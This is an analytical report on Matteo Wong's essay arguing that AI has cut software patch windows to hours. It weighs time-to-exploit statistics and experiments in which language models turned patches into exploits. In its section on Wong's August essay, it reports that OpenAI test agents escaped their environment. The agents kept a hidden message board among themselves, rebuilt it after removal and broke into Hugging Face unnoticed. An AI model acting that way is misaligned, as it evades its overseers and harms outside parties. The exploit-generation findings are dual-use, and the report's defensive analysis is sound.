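# Matteo Wong's "How long until AI hacks everything?" and the shrinking time to patch software

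## What did Matteo Wong argue?

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone do what the program's makers meant to prevent, such as reading other customers' records or taking control of the machine. The usual remedy is a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. A patch protects only the machines it is installed on, and an organization can take days, weeks or months to install it. *How long until AI hacks everything?*, an essay the journalist Matteo Wong published in November 2026, is about how much of that time organizations still have.

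Wong writes about AI for The Atlantic, which is presumably where the essay appeared. He argues that AI has cut the time organizations have to patch a newly disclosed flaw from about a month to 24 hours, and that before long it could be as little as 30 minutes. The rest of this report uses only these figures from the essay, not Wong's sources for them or any advice to readers. The title asks when AI will hack everything, but the figures measure only the speed of attacks, not how many systems they reach. An attacker who needs half an hour instead of a month will probably get into more systems, but how many more depends on what those systems run, who can connect to them and what other defenses they have.

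The essay came out in a month when patching was being blamed for a run of technology outages. Gil (2026), in *AI May Be Breaking Everything Because It’s Finding Too Many Things*, cited a Washington Sun report that the National Security Agency and Wall Street executives had told members of Congress that the outages came from the rush to fix vulnerabilities that AI had discovered. A congressional official told the Sun that organizations were pushing through more patches at once "than the system was designed for". The Sun's sources are anonymous, so the diagnosis is tentative, but the risk of causing an outage is one reason organizations do not install every patch as soon as it arrives.

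### The life of a vulnerability

Suppose that twenty thousand companies run an invented program called Tallybox on their web servers to let customers download their invoices. On March 2 a security researcher notices that a certain kind of request makes Tallybox send anybody's invoice. The researcher, who is the only person who knows, writes privately to the firm that makes Tallybox, and they agree on an embargo, which means keeping the vulnerability secret until a patch is ready. Ninety days is a common limit, after which many researchers publish even if the patch isn't ready. The Tallybox firm takes ten weeks to finish its patch.

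If a criminal finds the same flaw in April and starts stealing invoices, the flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers use before a patch exists. Customers couldn't protect themselves by updating their software, because there would be no patch to install.

Suppose that this doesn't happen. On May 11 the firm releases the patch along with an advisory, a short notice that lists the vulnerable versions and rates the danger. This is disclosure, the moment the vulnerability becomes public. On every server that still runs the old version the flaw is now an n-day: public, patched, and still present. (The n stands for the number of days since disclosure.)

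An attacker who knows about a flaw still needs an exploit, a working method or program that uses the flaw to attack a system. Somebody finishes one on May 14, and the first company loses its invoices on May 15. The time to exploit is the time from disclosure to the first known use in an attack, which here is four days. If the criminal in the previous paragraphs had struck on May 5, it would have been minus six days.

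One Tallybox customer, a wholesaler, installs updates once a month and installs this one on June 9. A working exploit has existed since May 14, so the wholesaler's exposure time is 26 days. Its patch window, the time it had to install the patch before attacks were likely, was three or four days, though nobody could have known that on May 11. Another customer cannot update because its accounting system works only with the old version, so it closes the invoice page to everyone outside the office network. This is a mitigation, a measure that blocks or limits an attack without fixing the vulnerability.

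Wong's figures of a month, 24 hours and 30 minutes are all patch windows. They are easy to confuse with the time it takes to write an exploit or the time organizations actually take to install a patch. In the Tallybox case, the patch window is about four days, writing the exploit takes about three days, and installing the patch takes about 29 days.

A real case from 2026 went much the same way until its last day. Pearlman (2026) recounts in *PHP2Shell* how researchers at the security firm Calif, working with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, found in early August a way to take over machines running PHP, the software behind around 70% of the world's websites. A small group kept the secret for about ten weeks while it prepared a fix that changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. On October 20, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to appear on forums. Calif mistakenly published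 a video of its exploit working. The next morning, the software supplier Chainguard released finished builds containing the fix, which revealed what the fix was.

The plan was to release the patch before announcing the flaw, but the embargo broke more than six hours early, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *The Hackening*. Mowshowitz also quotes an account by Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, whose company learned on a Friday only that something was coming in PHP and found the flaw itself that same night. An embargo assumes that outsiders will not soon find the same flaw. That assumption is weak if a hint and a night's work are enough to find it, and an attacker with similar tools could have done what Chainguard did.

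### Why a patch informs attackers, and where the month came from

A patch is a set of changes to a program, so anyone with both the old and new versions can compare them to see where the flaw was. The advisory describes what an intruder could do with the flaw and lists the affected versions. After May 11, a criminal interested in Tallybox knows that a flaw exists and roughly where it is, instead of having to search the whole program for one that might not exist. Keeping the source code private makes the comparison slower, but specialists can still compare the versions of the program that the maker ships.

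If software makers held the patch back, every customer would stay vulnerable while the flaw was secret and have no defence once it got out. So makers publish the patch, and customers' safety then depends on whether they install it before attackers build an exploit. Attackers still have to find a way to reach the faulty code from outside and make the method reliable. This used to take scarce skill and a good deal of patience, and in Wong's argument AI changes that. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, quote Amazon's chief information security officer, CJ Moses, as saying that AI makes it easier to turn a patch, or the advisory about it, into a working exploit. Ezra and Zhang write for a venture capital firm's newsletter, but Moses can draw on evidence from decoy servers that Amazon sets up to attract attackers and record what they try.

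Researchers also often release proof-of-concept code, a small demonstration that a flaw is real, so that organizations can test their own systems. Attackers can use the same code as the first draft of an exploit. *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike recorded an attack that began 35 minutes after such code came out.

The monthly cycle dates from 2003, when Microsoft began releasing most of its security patches on the second Tuesday of each month. Other large software makers follow similar calendars. "Patch Tuesday" has become more work for IT departments during 2026, and Runtime complains in *The smallest Patch Tuesday of the rest of your life* that patches are getting harder to manage every month. Companies built their own procedures around this schedule. Neely (2026), in *Hours, not weeks (McKinsey & Company)*,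 summarizes a McKinsey article that lists monthly patch cycles and boards that often meet once a week to approve changes. McKinsey does not regard these practices as negligent. Patches sometimes break things, and a company that tests them first and installs them together on a quiet night keeps its systems running and its auditors satisfied.

Defenders chose the month between updates for their own convenience. With a zero-day, they have no time to patch before attacks can begin, and the PHP flaws came close to that, since Amazon's decoys caught attempts to exploit them 12 hours before the fix was out. Even when a patch existed, an attacker could always have been ready in a week. The month was tolerable because attackers ignored most vulnerabilities, and organizations could often wait to see which ones were exploited. The US government lists those in its public Known Exploited Vulnerabilities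 catalogue, which many security teams use to set priorities. In a passage that appears in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), Jen Easterly, who used to head the agency that maintains the catalogue, wrote that the period in which defenders can wait for someone to confirm an attack "is shrinking" for widely used products that face the internet.

### Wong's essays before November

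Wong had been developing this argument in earlier articles. *Chatbots Are Becoming Really, Really Good Criminals*, also in The Atlantic, described an arms race in which AI helps attackers find flaws and helps defenders patch them, after which attackers use AI to look for flaws in the patches. ACTION, a research institute at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reproduces the passage. Neither side gains a permanent advantage in that account. Wong's 2026 essays are darker. *Claude Mythos Is Everyone's Problem*, published in April and excerpted under its own title by beSpacific and Currier (2026), already contained the November question in its subtitle, "What happens when AI can hack everything?" Wong was responding to an announcement by the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, with exploits for every major operating system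 and browser. Wong attributed these claims to the company. Wong worried less about the state of anyone's patching than about who held such a tool, because a private firm now had abilities that had belonged to elite hacking units in a few states, with little to govern it beyond its own morals and its investors.

By June, Wong was writing about a wider range of attackers. *Assume You Will Be Hacked*, which beSpacific also excerpted, opens with him considering whether to take money out of a savings account and buy gold. Its main statistic comes from Palo Alto Networks, a security company that counted four times as many daily attacks on its clients in 2025 as in 2024. This is a vendor's count of attacks on its own customers, and it doesn't measure how soon after disclosure the attacks came. The essay is more useful for its explanation of why slow patching had worked, a passage reprinted in NextDraft's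 *Hacky Track*. Wong writes that, outside a few fields such as submarines and space stations, programmers release code without much rigorous testing and fix it when someone reports a bug. This was "more or less fine" because vulnerabilities were hard to find and skilled hackers were few. If that is right, the month defenders had to patch depended on hacking skill being scarce, and they would lose that time if the skill became common. The November essay relies on this premise, whether or not it is restated there.

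*It May Be Time to Panic About AI* followed in August, and Holmes (2026), in *P(doom) rising*, posted the full text to a mailing list. In this essay the intruders are the AI models themselves, working as agents, which carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. During testing at OpenAI, agents with hard or impossible assignments broke out of their closed environment to look for the answers online. They set up a message board inside a company program, left one another notes, rebuilt the board after OpenAI removed it, and eventually spent days breaking into Hugging Face, a site that hosts tools for AI developers. This activity began in early May and went on for months without OpenAI noticing. Most of the essay is about control over AI, and Wong acknowledges that the idea of agents acting collectively against human instructions is still speculation. Wong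 also points out that stories about all-powerful models may benefit a company about to sell shares.

In the August essay, Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook who now works for an AI coding company, expected criminals and intelligence services to be using swarms of agents "in a matter of months", and thought IT staff would be unable to keep up for a while. He said that an agent facing a patched system will find a new bug, write an exploit for it and move on. This is a stronger claim than the one about the month and the 24 hours. If agents can produce zero-days whenever they need them, an organization that installs every patch within a minute is still exposed, so the length of the patch window no longer determines who gets hacked.

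Wong's August essay is in some tension with his argument in April that the danger lay in a few companies holding the capability. He now counts several Chinese firms among those with highly capable hacking models. One firm he names, Moonshot, makes open-weight models, whose parameters are public, so anyone can run and change them, and neither the company's morals nor its investors control how the copies are used.

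### What happened, why, and what comes next

The November argument is that AI has cut the time available to patch software from a month to a day and may soon cut it to half an hour. This combines a claim about the past, a claim about causes and a forecast, and any one of them could be wrong even if the others were right.

Wong argues that the window for patching software has shrunk from about a month to 24 hours. But the month is how long defenders customarily took to patch, while the 24 hours depends on how soon attackers strike, so comparing them would show a large drop even if attackers had always been quick. A fair comparison would measure the time to exploit in the same way for both periods. Neely cites McKinsey figures of roughly this kind, which put that time at about three weeks as recently as 2025 and at hours in 2026. The drop is therefore unlikely to be only an artefact of comparing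 two different things, but its size depends heavily on which vulnerabilities are counted.

The shrinking time to patch does not by itself show that AI is the cause. Published proof-of-concept code and leaks of embargoed vulnerability details also shorten an attacker's work, with or without AI. AI may also contribute indirectly. Defenders use it to find more flaws, which leads to more patches, and each patch gives attackers another hint and adds work for the people who install it. To show that attackers' use of AI has shortened the time to patch, one would want cases in which they demonstrably used it and would have been slower without it.

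A figure of about half an hour has circulated since May, when, according to Edge Briefing AI's *AI agents self-replicate at 81% success*, the news site The Decoder reported that AI tools could turn a published patch into a working exploit in that time. But that covers only building the exploit. Before attacking a particular organization, attackers also have to notice the patch, decide that it is worth the trouble, and find machines that still lack it. Automation can shorten each of these steps, so 30 minutes is a conceivable patch window for popular software that is easy to reach from the internet, but it is a poor guide for other software. For example, the Tallybox customer that closed its invoice page to outsiders never installed the patch, yet even with a perfect exploit, an attacker on the internet would first need another way into its network.

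## Has the time to patch really fallen from a month to a day?

For a single flaw such as the one in Tallybox, the time to exploit is the date of the first known attack minus the date of disclosure. A figure for a whole year combines many such numbers, and it can depend more on the method used to combine them than on what attackers did.

### Ten invented flaws

Take ten flaws that attackers used in one year, including Tallybox, with times to exploit of −2, 1, 4, 5, 9, 15, 24, 40, 90 and 414 days. The negative number is for a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploited before it was disclosed. The mean is 60 days, and the median, the midpoint when the times are sorted, is 12 days. Attackers exploited two of the ten flaws within a day of disclosure or before it. An analyst could honestly report that organizations had two months to patch, that they had 12 days, or that they had at most a day for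 one flaw in five.

In the second year, nine new flaws have the same numbers as the first nine. The tenth is a zero-day that spies used for 196 days before anyone disclosed it. The mean drops from 60 days to −1, but the median drops only from 12 to 7, and the share attacked within a day rises from 20% to 30%. On average, attacks now come before disclosure, but half of the flaws still give defenders at least nine days.

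Only flaws that attackers first used after disclosure have a patch window. Without the zero-days, the median window fell only from 15 days in the first year to 12 in the second.

The mean also depends on when the list is drawn up. A list of the first year's flaws made twelve months after the last disclosure would have left out the one that took 414 days, because nobody had attacked it yet, and the mean would have been about 21 days instead of 60. The latest year in a real series is also missing attacks that haven't happened yet, so its mean tends to rise as the slow ones are added.

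### Where the published figures come from

The best-known series comes from Mandiant, an incident-response firm that Google owns. Ezra and Zhang reproduce its averages: 63 days in 2018–19, 44 in 2020–21, 32 in 2021–22, five in 2023, −1 in 2024 and −7 in 2025. On this measure, the time was about a month in 2021–22 and had fallen to less than a week by 2023.

The averages are negative largely because of zero-days. Google's review of zero-day attacks counted 90 zero-days in 2025, after 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 30, 2026), a later study by the same Google team, counted 127 exploited flaws in total for 2025, according to Greig's news report, *Google* (2026). If the two counts cover roughly the same flaws, about seven in ten of the flaws exploited that year were zero-days.

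VulnCheck, a company that collects evidence of exploitation, found a much lower share. *The patch tsunami is here, and it's not someone else's problem* (Selden, 2026), an opinion piece for Newsweek, cites VulnCheck's count of 432 exploited flaws in the first half of 2025. For 32.1% of them, the first evidence of an attack dated from the day of disclosure or earlier. Google probably sees more of the most capable attackers, since victims of serious break-ins hire Mandiant to investigate. Google's figure of −7 days is good evidence that such attackers rely on zero-days, but it is little help in judging how long a patch can wait.

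Ezra and Zhang compiled the 23 years of data advertised in their subtitle from separate reports. Their chart combines figures from Mandiant and Google, the security firms Qualys, Cyentia, Edgescan and GreyNoise, and Verizon, Microsoft and Amazon. In a note beneath it, they warn readers to treat the line for patching speed as a band, because it mixes half-lives, medians and means from different populations. Their yearly averages for time to exploit come from Mandiant and begin in 2018. Their publisher, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), invests in security companies, which stand to sell more when customers fear fast attacks.

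Another much-quoted source is the Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard by Sergej Epp, the security chief of the software company Sysdig. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, it matches 3,515 vulnerabilities with exploits, using the US government's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue and two VulnCheck collections. The median time from disclosure to exploit was 771 days for 2018 and 84 for 2021. StackHawk (2026), a company that sells security testing, adds that the median was "on the floor" by 2023 and that the mean has since turned negative, even with the extremes at both ends excluded. The negative mean doesn't prove StackHawk's inference that most of the flaws are now attacked before disclosure, because a large minority of flaws exploited long before disclosure could also pull the mean below zero. A median near zero is stronger evidence, since it means that about half of the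 flaws were exploited on or before the day of disclosure.

The 771-day figure is somewhat doubtful. Flaws from 2018 have had eight years for a late first attack to be recorded, compared with little more than one for flaws from 2025. The government's catalogue opened in November 2021, so if the dashboard ever uses the listing date as the attack date, a flaw from 2018 would show a gap of nearly three years or more. One of the VulnCheck collections gathers exploit code, whose publication doesn't show that anyone has been attacked with it.

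*Time To Exploit Approaches Zero*, a blog post by the network-security company Agilicus, cites the same dashboard to say that organizations had two and a half years to patch in 2018, a month in 2025, and almost no time now. This could be where Wong's month comes from, though nothing confirms it. If so, the sudden drop in 2026 is in the mean for an unfinished year, while the median on the same dashboard had been near zero since 2023.

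Rapid7, a security company, measured the time from a flaw's publication to its listing in the government's catalogue. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*, the median fell from 8.5 days to five in 2025 and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. The mean is almost six times the median, so a few slow cases raise it considerably.

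Rapid7 reported that in the third quarter of 2026, attackers exploited high- and critical-severity flaws an average of three days after disclosure, and that 71% of the exploitation it tracked came within seven days. Together, these figures, which Selden cites, imply a shorter average for most of the flaws. If the average is a mean and both figures cover the same cases, the 29% that took more than a week account for at least two of the three days, so the rest must average less than a day and a half. That is close to Wong's 24 hours, although some of these flaws may be zero-days.

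Inquirer Technology's *Cyberattacks are getting faster as AI helps hackers scale* (2026) reports an equally steep figure from CrowdStrike, that attackers exploited 88% of vulnerabilities with public proof-of-concept code within 48 hours in the first half of 2026. Presumably this means that when attackers exploited a flaw with public code, they did so within 48 hours in 88% of cases. It can hardly mean that they exploited 88% of all such flaws, because Google knew of only 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of the year, and researchers publish far more proofs of concept than that.

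Two other widely repeated claims are harder to check. Neely cites "industry tracking data" for McKinsey's claim that the time fell from three weeks to hours, but doesn't name the data or the kind of average. Microsoft said in an August 2026 blog post that the patch window had collapsed and that attackers' timelines are "increasingly measured in hours". The post gives no sample, dates or counts, and it ends by promoting Microsoft's work on protecting systems that are waiting for a patch. In Microsoft's (2026) annual Digital Defense Report, two executives write that AI has compressed "the security cycle from days to minutes", a phrase that could cover much more than the time from disclosure to attack.

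| Measurement | Period | Sample | Clock starts at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, in Ezra and Zhang | 2018–19 to 2025 | Exploited flaws that Mandiant and Google tracked | Disclosure | Mean: 63, 44, 32, 5, −1, −7 days |
| Zero Day Clock, in Resilient Cyber and StackHawk | 2018 to 2026 | 3,515 pairs of flaw and exploit | Disclosure | Median: 771 days (2018), 84 (2021), near zero from 2023 |
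| Earlier Google analysis, in StackHawk | Before 2026 | Flaws first exploited after disclosure | Release of the patch | 12% within a day, 29% within a week, 56% within a month |
| VulnCheck, in Selden | January–June 2025 | 432 exploited flaws | Disclosure | 32.1% on or before the day |
| Rapid7, in Infosecurity Magazine | 2025, against the year before | Flaws in the US catalogue | Publication (ends at listing) | Median 8.5 to 5 days; mean 61 to 28.5 |
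| McKinsey, in Neely | 2025 to 2026 | Unnamed tracking data on critical flaws | Disclosure | About three weeks to "hours" |
| CrowdStrike, in Inquirer Technology | January–June 2026 | Flaws with public demonstration code | Unclear | 88% within 48 hours |
| Microsoft | August 2026 | None given | Disclosure | "Hours" |
| Rapid7, in Selden | July–September 2026 | Exploited flaws of high or critical severity | Disclosure | Average 3 days; 71% within 7 days |
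| Google trends study | January–August 2026 | 141 exploited flaws | No clock: a monthly count | About 18 a month, against 10.5 in 2025 |

A fall of the size Wong describes did happen, but mostly two or three years before his essay. Only two series, Mandiant's and the Zero Day Clock's, go back far enough to show it. Mandiant's mean fell from 32 days in 2021–22 to below zero in 2024, and the Zero Day Clock's median fell from 84 days in 2021 to about zero in 2023. For a serious flaw that attackers do use in 2026, Rapid7's three days is the best estimate in the table, and a day or two is realistic once somebody has published demonstration code.

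The earlier Google analysis is the only one in the table that clearly excludes zero-days, and it is also the least alarming. Even among flaws that attackers eventually exploited, 44% went unexploited for more than a month after the patch. Nobody appears to have published the same breakdown for 2026, the comparison most needed to assess Wong's claim.

### When the clock starts

The same flaw can give a figure of about a month or a day, depending on whether the count starts when the patch is released or when demonstration code is published. On July 14, 2026, Microsoft patched a flaw in SharePoint, a program that many organizations run on their own servers to share documents. The flaw let an outsider pose as a legitimate user. Expert Insights' *Hackers Exploit Microsoft SharePoint Vulnerability After PoC Release* reports that Rapid7 published a technical analysis with demonstration code on August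 11. The next day Defused, a company that runs decoy servers, reported that attackers had tried Rapid7's code on its decoys. SANS (2026), a security training organization, put the gap between the code's publication and its use by attackers at under 24 hours.

Attackers took less than a day measured from the demonstration, but 29 days measured from the patch, so an organization that patched every month would probably have been safe from these attempts. Other records give different dates. Codekeeper notes that sensors run by KEVIntel had logged attempts since July 19, five days after the patch. ThreatCluster's *Active Exploitation of Microsoft SharePoint JWT Token Bypass Vulnerability* (2026), an automated digest of security news, dates a public exploit to July 28, two weeks before Rapid7's. The US government added the flaw to its catalogue on August 18, according to the official record, MITRE's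 *CVE-2026-55040* (2026). A study would therefore measure 35 days from patch to attack if it used catalogue dates, and five if it used KEVIntel's sensors.

The end of the interval being measured is no clearer than the start. Codekeeper points out that the SharePoint evidence came from sensors and decoys, with no confirmed victims, and that Microsoft had not yet confirmed any real attacks. Similarly, somebody probed for a flaw in PraisonAI, an open-source framework for building AI agents, less than four hours after the flaw was disclosed. A probe is a request that checks whether a server is there and might be vulnerable. This one is good evidence that people or programs watch new advisories around the clock, but not that anyone broke in or had a working exploit.

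Actual break-ins took longer where researchers could date them. SANS summarizes an investigation of attacks on vCenter, a VMware program that companies use to manage virtual servers. Its maker, Broadcom, released the patch on July 29, 2026. The first compromised systems contacted the attackers' machines on August 3, another 151 followed the next day, and the total reached 343 of an eventual 361 by August 5. An organization that patched within four days would have escaped this campaign, while one that took a week would have been exposed to nearly all of it. The timing was similar in February, after BeyondTrust disclosed a flaw in its software for controlling remote access. Greig reports that Google saw one group of attackers exploit the flaw within four days and five more within seven.

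### The flaws nobody attacks

These times cover only the small minority of flaws that somebody attacked. By Google's count, software makers and researchers disclosed 5,045 vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,477 in July, and August set another record with 10,740. The number that attackers are known to have exploited also rose, from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to about 18 a month between January and August 2026.

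Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, counted 48,196 flaws disclosed in 2025. Google's 127 exploited flaws are about one in 380 of those. For 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had counted more than 67,000 disclosures by late September. Google's 141 exploited flaws are about one in 475 of those, although CISA's count runs a few weeks longer than Google's. Disclosures per month were about 1.9 times the 2025 rate, and exploited flaws 1.7 times. On these figures, a new flaw was no more likely to come under known attack in 2026 than in 2025, and organizations faced more attacks because there were more flaws. A handful of suppliers, including Oracle and the router company Totolink, accounted for many of the 2026 disclosures and so for some of the growth.

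Broader counts of exploited flaws give higher shares. VulnCheck's 432 exploited flaws in half a year would be about 1.8% of the disclosures in that time, though some of them may have been older flaws. Ezra and Zhang cite a figure of about 6% for the share of all published vulnerabilities ever seen exploited, but that count has accumulated over many years. Even at 6%, most flaws never have a known attack, so the median time to exploit across all disclosed flaws isn't a day or a month. "24 hours to patch" therefore describes only the few flaws that attackers exploit, though an organization can't tell in advance which ones those will be.

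The statistics also cover only attacks that somebody noticed. VulnCheck found more than three times as many exploited flaws in half of 2025 as Google did in the whole year, and Google acknowledges that it can count only the exploitation it tracks. If investigators never detect an attack, the flaw is missing from the sample. If they miss the first attack and find a later one, they record a time to exploit that is too long. Both errors hide fast and quiet attackers, so the true times could be shorter than the published ones.

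Better detection also distorts the trend. When defenders set up more decoys and share reports sooner, they catch first attacks earlier, so the measured time falls even if attackers are no faster. Counts of zero-days have the same weakness. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Entries Tagged "hacking"*, reproduces an article about an earlier year in which recorded zero-day attacks more than doubled. The experts its reporters spoke to thought defenders were catching more of the attacks, and none believed that the attacks themselves had doubled.

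### How much of the fall is due to AI?

Most of the fall came too early for AI agents to explain it. Mandiant's mean fell by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025, and 58 days of that drop came by 2023. The Zero Day Clock's median fell from 771 days to 84 by 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ezra and Zhang think that AI has made exploits easy to produce, but they concede that attacks were already coming before patches "before agentic AI existed". They attribute this to professionals, mostly state groups and ransomware crews, who were breaking into internet-facing appliances before the makers shipped patches.

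That work was well funded. VulnCheck linked 39 vulnerabilities to ransomware attacks in 2025, according to a news article reposted on longform.social, and attackers had used more than half of them as zero-days. About a third still had no public or commercial exploit code in January 2026, which suggests that ransomware gangs write their own exploits and keep them private. The article also reports that spyware vendors had overtaken traditional state-backed hackers in Google's count of zero-days with a known user. Some of these groups may have used AI by 2025, but they had reasons to pay for speed and secrecy long before then.

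If AI has changed the pace, the change should be clearest among n-days, and Google's trends study does find the 2026 growth there. Its researchers, quoted by Greig, attribute the increase to quick, targeted use of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". They explain this more cautiously, writing that it is "possible" that attackers find it easier to automate the analysis of patches, advisories and demonstration code with AI than to discover zero-days.

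By November, Google had uncovered an AI framework designed to analyze security patches and generate exploits, according to Laurente-Ticong (2026) in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a short notice of its quarterly findings, describes attackers as shifting to autonomous attacks and advertises the company's own AI defenses in the same sentence. The framework is strong evidence that attackers want to automate this step, but it doesn't show how many attacks they have sped up, or by how much.

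Individual attacks come closer to proof, especially the PaperCut campaign of late August, in which AI agents wrote exploits for flaws that were four days old. But the first group to exploit the BeyondTrust flaw in February also needed no more than four days, and Greig doesn't mention those attackers using AI. The agents may have increased the number of people who can work at that speed. Time to exploit doesn't measure this, because it covers only the time until the first attack, no matter how many attackers follow.

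A better test would track only n-days with no published demonstration code. Attackers have to work out how to exploit these flaws from the patch and the advisory, so a sharp fall in the time this takes after 2025 would point to AI rather than to copying published code. The figures in the table don't separate these flaws from the others.

Mandiant's average could rise even as attackers exploit more flaws. If AI mainly lets them exploit more n-days, each a day or two after disclosure, those small positive numbers would pull up an average that stood at −7 days in 2025. In the invented second year above, ten extra flaws attacked after two days each would double the number of flaws under attack and raise the mean from −1 to 0.5.

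Defenders' use of AI can also raise the number of exploited flaws, even if attackers get no faster, because it leads to more disclosures. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI began using their models to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers could exploit them. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, counted about 2,500 disclosures of high or critical severity by notable organizations in July, roughly five times the monthly record before the announcement. The effect on exploitation may take time to appear. Cisco Talos (2026) found disclosures up 49% on the year before, at close to 200 a day by the end of June, but judged that the real-world impact had not yet increased to match.

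An AI research agent built by the firm Hacktron AI found the BeyondTrust flaw without human help, and the first group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure.

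## Can AI turn a patch into an attack in 30 minutes?

AI can turn some patches into working exploits in half an hour or less, but the fastest cases involve simple flaws in software that anyone can download and study. In tests on the Firefox browser in 2026, the best model needed almost an hour for its first working exploit and failed on more than half of the flaws. An attacker with a working exploit still has to find a vulnerable target.

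### From patch to exploit

Suppose the patch for Tallybox adds one check, which confirms that an invoice belongs to the customer requesting it before the server sends it. Anyone who compares the two versions can see the new check and infer that the old version sent invoices to whoever requested them. Many security patches are this revealing because they add the check that the programmer forgot. A patch is harder to read if the maker mixes it with hundreds of unrelated changes.

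An attacker first works out which change in the patch matters for security and what would have gone wrong without it. They then set up a test machine that runs the old version roughly as real customers do. Next they write the exploit, usually after many failed attempts, and run it against both versions. If it works on the old version and fails on the new one, it uses the flaw that the patch removed rather than another bug.

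AI has made patches quick and easy to read. PentesterLab (2026), which teaches security testing, says that finding the relevant change takes minutes and getting a model's explanation takes seconds. If the explanation is wrong, asking again takes almost no effort. This ease of retrying probably matters as much as the speed, because attackers had good reason to skip most patches when studying one could take a day and lead nowhere.

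Agents also speed up writing and checking exploits, because they can see whether each attempt crashes the program, then revise and try again without waiting for a person. How much they help with setting up a test copy depends on the software. An agent can install a free program by itself, but somebody has to buy or borrow a hospital scanner before testing attacks on it. Published timings mostly leave this step out, since the researchers supply the test machine or choose software that is easy to set up.

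### The experiment behind the figure

The half-hour figure that has circulated since May comes from Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at the internet company Cloudflare. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* brought it to a wider audience. The makers of React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, had just patched several flaws and explained them in a blog post. Anand read the post, looked at the changes and had a working exploit 30 minutes later. A language model explained the changes, located the vulnerable code and wrote the exploit, while Anand guided it.

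The exploit could only cause a denial of service, which stops a program from responding. The Decoder leaves this out. Such an exploit would take Tallybox's invoice page offline but wouldn't give the criminal any invoices. Anand thought that the same flaw could lead to something worse with more work, but the 30 minutes doesn't include that work. The target was a test application on Anand's own computer, so the test didn't involve finding a victim or evading a security team.

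This is weak evidence of how quickly AI can turn a patch into an attack. Anand reports one success without giving the model's name, the cost or the number of attempts, so there is no success rate. Nobody timed the same job without AI, and the "days to weeks" it supposedly used to take is Anand's estimate. Anand has worked in security for more than ten years and belongs to a team that reached the final of the DEF CON hacking competition three times in a row, so a novice with the same model might have needed much longer. Anand's conclusion, which was more careful than the headline, was that the job takes minutes for simple flaws and maybe hours for complex ones.

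Wong's 30-minute figure may come from this experiment, but the only evidence is that the numbers match. If it does, Wong has taken the time needed to make an exploit and used it to forecast how long people will have to patch their software.

### How often models succeed

In a 2024 test by Fang and colleagues, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of disclosed flaws, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). The older GPT-3.5, the open-source models of the time and commercial vulnerability scanners exploited none of them.

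By August 2025, two independent researchers had automated the whole sequence for flaws in open-source packages. Their system read the advisory and the patch, wrote a small vulnerable application and an exploit for it, and tested the exploit on the vulnerable and patched versions. They report in *Can AI weaponize new CVEs in under 15 minutes?* that an exploit took 10 to 15 minutes and cost about a dollar. (A CVE is a vulnerability's entry in the public catalogue.) Fanatical Futurist's *AI helps criminals exploit CVE vulnerabilities 5 minutes after publication* (2025) reports 14 exploits and says the approach needed hands-on tweaking. The experiment was run by researchers rather than criminals, and the article itself gives 15 minutes for the quickest exploits, not the 5 in its headline.

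So half an hour was not a record in May 2026. But the system in the 2025 experiment attacked an application it had written to contain the flaw. That may be much easier than attacking a real company's website, where the same package sits behind logins and other code.

Anthropic ran a harder test on well-defended software. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave the company's models the patches for 18 flaws in the part of Firefox that runs websites' code and 21 flaws in the core of Windows. The models had to crash the unpatched program and then take control. For Firefox, control meant reading a secret file that a website's code should not be able to reach. For Windows, it meant giving an ordinary user's account full power over the machine. The table compares Claude Mythos Preview, which was not public, with Opus 4.8, the best of the public models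 tested.

| Task | Flaws | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview's first success | All its successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash Firefox's engine | 18 | 11 | 14 | 12 minutes | About 3 hours |
| Take control of Firefox's engine | 18 | 2 | 8 | Just under 1 hour | About 12 hours |
| Crash Windows | 21 | 15 | 18 | 31 minutes | Within 6 hours |
| Take control of Windows | 21 | 0 | 8 | Not stated | "Hours" |

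A crash proves that the model has found the flaw and can trigger it on demand, which Xiao and colleagues count among the hardest steps. Mythos Preview produced a crash within 40 minutes for 13 of the Firefox flaws. Thirty minutes is therefore a realistic time for finding and triggering a flaw even in difficult software, but too short for taking control. Anand's exploit and the 31-minute Windows result could also only cause crashes.

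The times are for the fastest of three attempts at each flaw, apparently with work on all the flaws starting at once. That is a fair measure for a well-funded attacker, who can run attempts side by side, but someone who can afford only one attempt at a flaw would often fail. When the researchers gave the models 50 attempts at each of the 18 Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview produced a crash every time for seven of them, and Opus 4.8 for only one.

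The models had no internet access and no human help once they started, but Anthropic's staff had prepared a good deal for them. In the Windows test, the staff supplied both versions of the program, a running test machine and an approximate reconstruction of the source code. The reconstructions took about two hours to compute for all the files together, which the times in the table don't include.

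Producing 18 Windows crashes with Mythos Preview cost about $2,200 in total, and the eight exploits that took control cost $15,700, or around $2,000 each. That is a lot of money for a teenager but very little for a ransomware gang. The 2025 system's exploits cost a dollar each, and most of the difference is probably due to the targets.

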